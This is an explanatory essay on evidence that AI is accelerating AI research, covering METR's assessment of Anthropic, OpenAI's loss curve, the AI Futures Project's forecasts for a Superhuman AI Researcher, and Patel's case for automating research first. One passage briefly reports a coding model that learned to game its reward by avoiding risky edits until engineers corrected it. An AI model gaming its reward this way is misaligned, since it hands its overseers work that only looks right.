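Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

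METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

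It also matters whether the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Readers can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers.

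Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. This agreement adds only a little support because both estimates use Anthropic's data.

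AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The doubling therefore came from people working with AI. It required neither continual learning nor a model that redesigns itself, so research can speed up a great deal without either.

### Why a doubling implies much faster researchers

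Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI research requires much more than doubling each researcher's speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better algorithms. AI mostly helps with the algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, they have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up AI caused.

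Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally:

*pace of algorithmic progress = √(computing power for experiments × speed of research work)*

If computing power grows no faster than before, making algorithms advance two to three times as fast requires research work to go four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, research may need to go about ten times as fast.

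Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up or thereabouts, which fits. But these reports may be exaggerated, and the square root, an exponent of 0.5, is an assumption. If labour counts for more than experiments and the exponent is 0.7, a speed-up of four or five times would make algorithms advance two and a half to three times as fast. Other evidence sets only a lower limit. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argued in July that Anthropic's contributors, who were merging eight times as much code as before AI, were probably working more than twice as fast.

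### The AI Futures Project's six methods

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough check, which takes the overall speed-up as 2 and AI's share of it as 0.8, gives nearly the same number. AI's contribution is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, if it multiplies with the other causes, and 1.8 if it adds to them. With the measured speed-up of 1.9 instead of 2, these become 1.67 and 1.72. The choice of formula matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. With the multiplying formula, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would leave about 1.2 for AI, and a speed-up of 3 would leave 2.4.

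The group calculates that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, the speed-up was behind schedule.

The AI Futures Model had not predicted such a change either. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of those from August, it put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. One likely reason is that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, so a large effect on research a year earlier required unusually fast progress. The group tried changing the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of its leading explanations is that AI coders close to the Automated Coder level already provide much of the benefit, which would mean the model placed the speed-up too late.

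The November update then used six methods to date the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps rising at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff's estimates of how much AI helps them keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
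| Speed-up per ECI point | Each gain in ability helps research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better AI software speeds up its own improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 are the right ones | February 2027 |

The first method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that research gets no faster, so the early date is due entirely to the current pace. The group's estimate moves from July to September when it allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

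Extending staff's estimates gives the latest date. Assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, because this leaves out the effect of further automation, but the estimates may be too high.

The automation method uses a graph of how much of Anthropic's research AI does. According to Patel, Claude "led" more than 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 90% by February 2027. Lifland and colleagues' date falls between these. A task Claude leads may still need people, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

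The fourth method extends a recent trend in which each additional ECI point has raised the speed-up by a larger factor than the one before. It gives December 2027 if staff's estimates are accurate, or July if nearly all the speed-up came within the past year. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software quickly without more computing power.

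Filtering discards simulations that have already turned out wrong. Of 10,000 simulations run with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 have a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Among simulations that match METR's figure, the median date is February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth between May and November is then slower than in most simulations that match METR's figure.

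February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates because it comes from the matching simulations, in which almost everything went fast. In the median case, AI's research taste already equaled a median researcher's by September. If the model's structure was wrong, rather than its inputs, these simulations may have produced the right speed-up for the wrong reasons.

Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so a mistake in how the company measures its progress could shift several of the forecast dates at once. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

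All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. A simple model that Kwa published at METR in February predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The group also forecasts a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Because that milestone covers all white-collar work, automated research would have to close the remaining gaps within months.

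Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that dates should move earlier, but thinks forecasters should have reacted months before, when the companies described the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

A second piece of evidence came on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. OpenAI measured it on its own code. Pachocki thinks progress at this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

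In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that across 13 models since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. For a loss measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by 17%. From February to November the loss fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

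AI-driven research is one possible cause, but a forum user called gw proposed a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described the model that appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied those two years of human work, and then used computing power it couldn't use before.

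A company that is catching up should return to its old pace once it has caught up, whereas automated research should keep the loss falling fast or make it fall faster. The models of 2027 will help show which explanation is right. For now, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence about automation, because gw's explanation fits the timing without assuming any help from AI.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

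The opposite can happen too. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but the ECI and another capability index showed no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that a possible explanation is that models differ in how well they use large numbers of tokens. A model that predicts each token better may not gain as much from a long chain of reasoning. Until someone tests this hypothesis, seven times faster progress in loss should not count as seven times faster progress towards AGI.

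### Patel's case for automating research first

In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that companies only needed to train an AI researcher, which could then solve human-like learning. By November 2026, he expected almost exactly that. He thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and could be only months away. He expected this to lead to AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

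Patel still thinks current models learn badly, and says they are worse than people at almost everything. One reader, who used AI at work every day, objected that he had seen nothing like the progress the essay described. Patel replied that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-specified programming is only a small part of that. AI can therefore reach human level in AI research while most workers notice little.

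AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel that this could happen quickly. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Computers can check proofs, and he thinks AI research has similarly clear goals, such as a lower loss or a cheaper training run.

He also thinks many advances in AI come from combining existing ideas. Sholto Douglas has argued to him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already recognised the value of attention. An AI that knows the whole literature and can try combinations without getting bored might find such ideas sooner.

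The last step in Patel's argument connects better research to better learning. He compares GPT-3 with GPT-6, which is better at almost everything, though both are narrow by human standards. He expects automated research to deliver as big an improvement in a single year, and thinks one or two more improvements of that size would produce systems that learn as people do.

The last step of this argument could be wrong even if the rest is right. Progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 brought large gains in knowledge, reasoning and programming, but models still can't learn a job over months. More progress of the same kind might not change that. Patel's conclusion requires automated researchers to find something that people did not find in six years of fast progress, or to take ordinary progress so far that this limitation no longer matters.

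### Choosing what to measure, and which questions to ask

Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work of building AGI is first turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat.

Patel answered that several good measures already exist, including loss on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on old texts can work out general relativity. He added that advances aimed at one measure often help elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

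The recent record gives each of them some support. Once a clear measure existed, leading models went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games within eight months. But Cursor's coding model learned to avoid risky edits when its reward favored doing so, and engineers had to notice and correct the problem. Learning a job is harder to measure than either, because a realistic test takes months and the result depends on a manager's opinion.

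A related question is who will produce the training data that each new skill requires. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, Patel compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in law or medicine, so automated researchers might do it too. However, the study covers public pretraining data, so it provides little evidence about the later training that gives models knowledge of particular jobs. Companies were paying doctors and other specialists for that later training in 2025.

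Patel quotes a different objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics, even though it is starting to automate proof. If AGI depends on a new way of thinking about learning, AI's success at proving other people's conjectures may be a poor guide to whether it can find one.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He also thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing topology is worth more than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies mainly want a method that works, and deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory.

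This reply is convincing for improvements to existing methods. Whether it also covers continual learning depends on what kind of solution is needed. Self-distillation, sparse memory and blocks that learn at different speeds already exist, and automated researchers could test thousands of combinations of them. If Sutton is right that the whole approach is wrong, the researchers would first have to ask a question that current measures don't reward.

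### Computing power and research judgement

Ege Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AI makes AI research more efficient, and that research produces still better AI, while computing power stays fixed and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate, because this feedback loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude before it runs out.

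By Cotra's formula, Patel's version requires a very large speedup in research. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 took just over six years, so fitting it into one year requires an overall pace about six times as fast. If training computation keeps growing as before and algorithms supplied half to two-thirds of past progress, algorithms have to advance 8.5 to 11 times as fast. Research work then has to go about 70 to 120 times as fast, even before easy ideas run out. That is roughly ten times the speedup Cotra estimates for Anthropic today.

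A more efficient algorithm does let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and one more year of acceleration is a much weaker claim than many orders of magnitude.

Computing power matters more if AI chooses experiments badly. John Schulman told Patel in September that research was still held back by areas where models had worse judgement or couldn't check themselves well. A model may write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive. Schulman also described a cycle in which each new model looks like AGI at first, then starts to seem stupid after about a month of use.

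One test of research judgement supports him. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results don't show that judgement is getting worse, but they give no sign that it improved as models got better at mathematics and programming.

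Defenders of an early date can answer that safety proposals are unusually hard to judge from a description. Researchers who want to lower a model's loss can test an idea in a small experiment and measure the result. An AI that is bad at judging ideas could test a hundred of them this way and keep the best. This works less well for ideas that help only in a large model, where one test may cost millions of dollars.

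Poor judgement by AI is compatible with METR's result, because people at Anthropic still choose what matters. It is harder to reconcile with the filtered AI Futures Model, in which AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September. It is also a bigger obstacle to a Superhuman AI Researcher than to a further speed-up, because that system has to replace the people who now supply the judgement.

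### How far apart the forecasters are

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027; superintelligence the same year | Automated research accelerates and removes other limitations |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in about 2028, previously 2031 | – |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research has goals that software can check |
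| John Schulman | AI better than top experts at all mental work on a computer in 2029 or 2030 | Progress continues, but weak judgement causes delays |
| Beren Millidge | The same milestone in about 2031 | Skills transfer from training to real work, but imperfectly |
| Ege Erdil | About 20% for AI beyond any human expert before 2029; even odds of full automation by 2040 | The feedback loop will probably be too weak |

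Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) reports the change by Sentinel, a forecasting group. Schulman and Millidge gave their dates in September, before METR's assessment, so they might give earlier ones now.

Most of the people in the table expect AI to do a growing share of AI research soon. They differ mainly over what happens next. Suppose two forecasters both give a 75% chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028. If one sees a 75% chance that this quickly leads to superintelligence and the other sees a 25% chance, their overall probabilities are 56% and 19%. These are close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for 2029, although neither gave this breakdown.

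Patel asked why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge's answer came closest to the three gaps. He said AI might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or practice environment, yet never generalise well to real work or learn continually. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. Charlie O'Neill suggested that today's networks and training methods might be far from the best learner a chip could run. In that case, even a million automated researchers might need to find a different design before progress took off.

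Erdil also told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop for computer games, and robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any Steam game would show that models can learn complicated new tasks without special preparation, because commercial games are longer and more varied than those in ARC-AGI-3.
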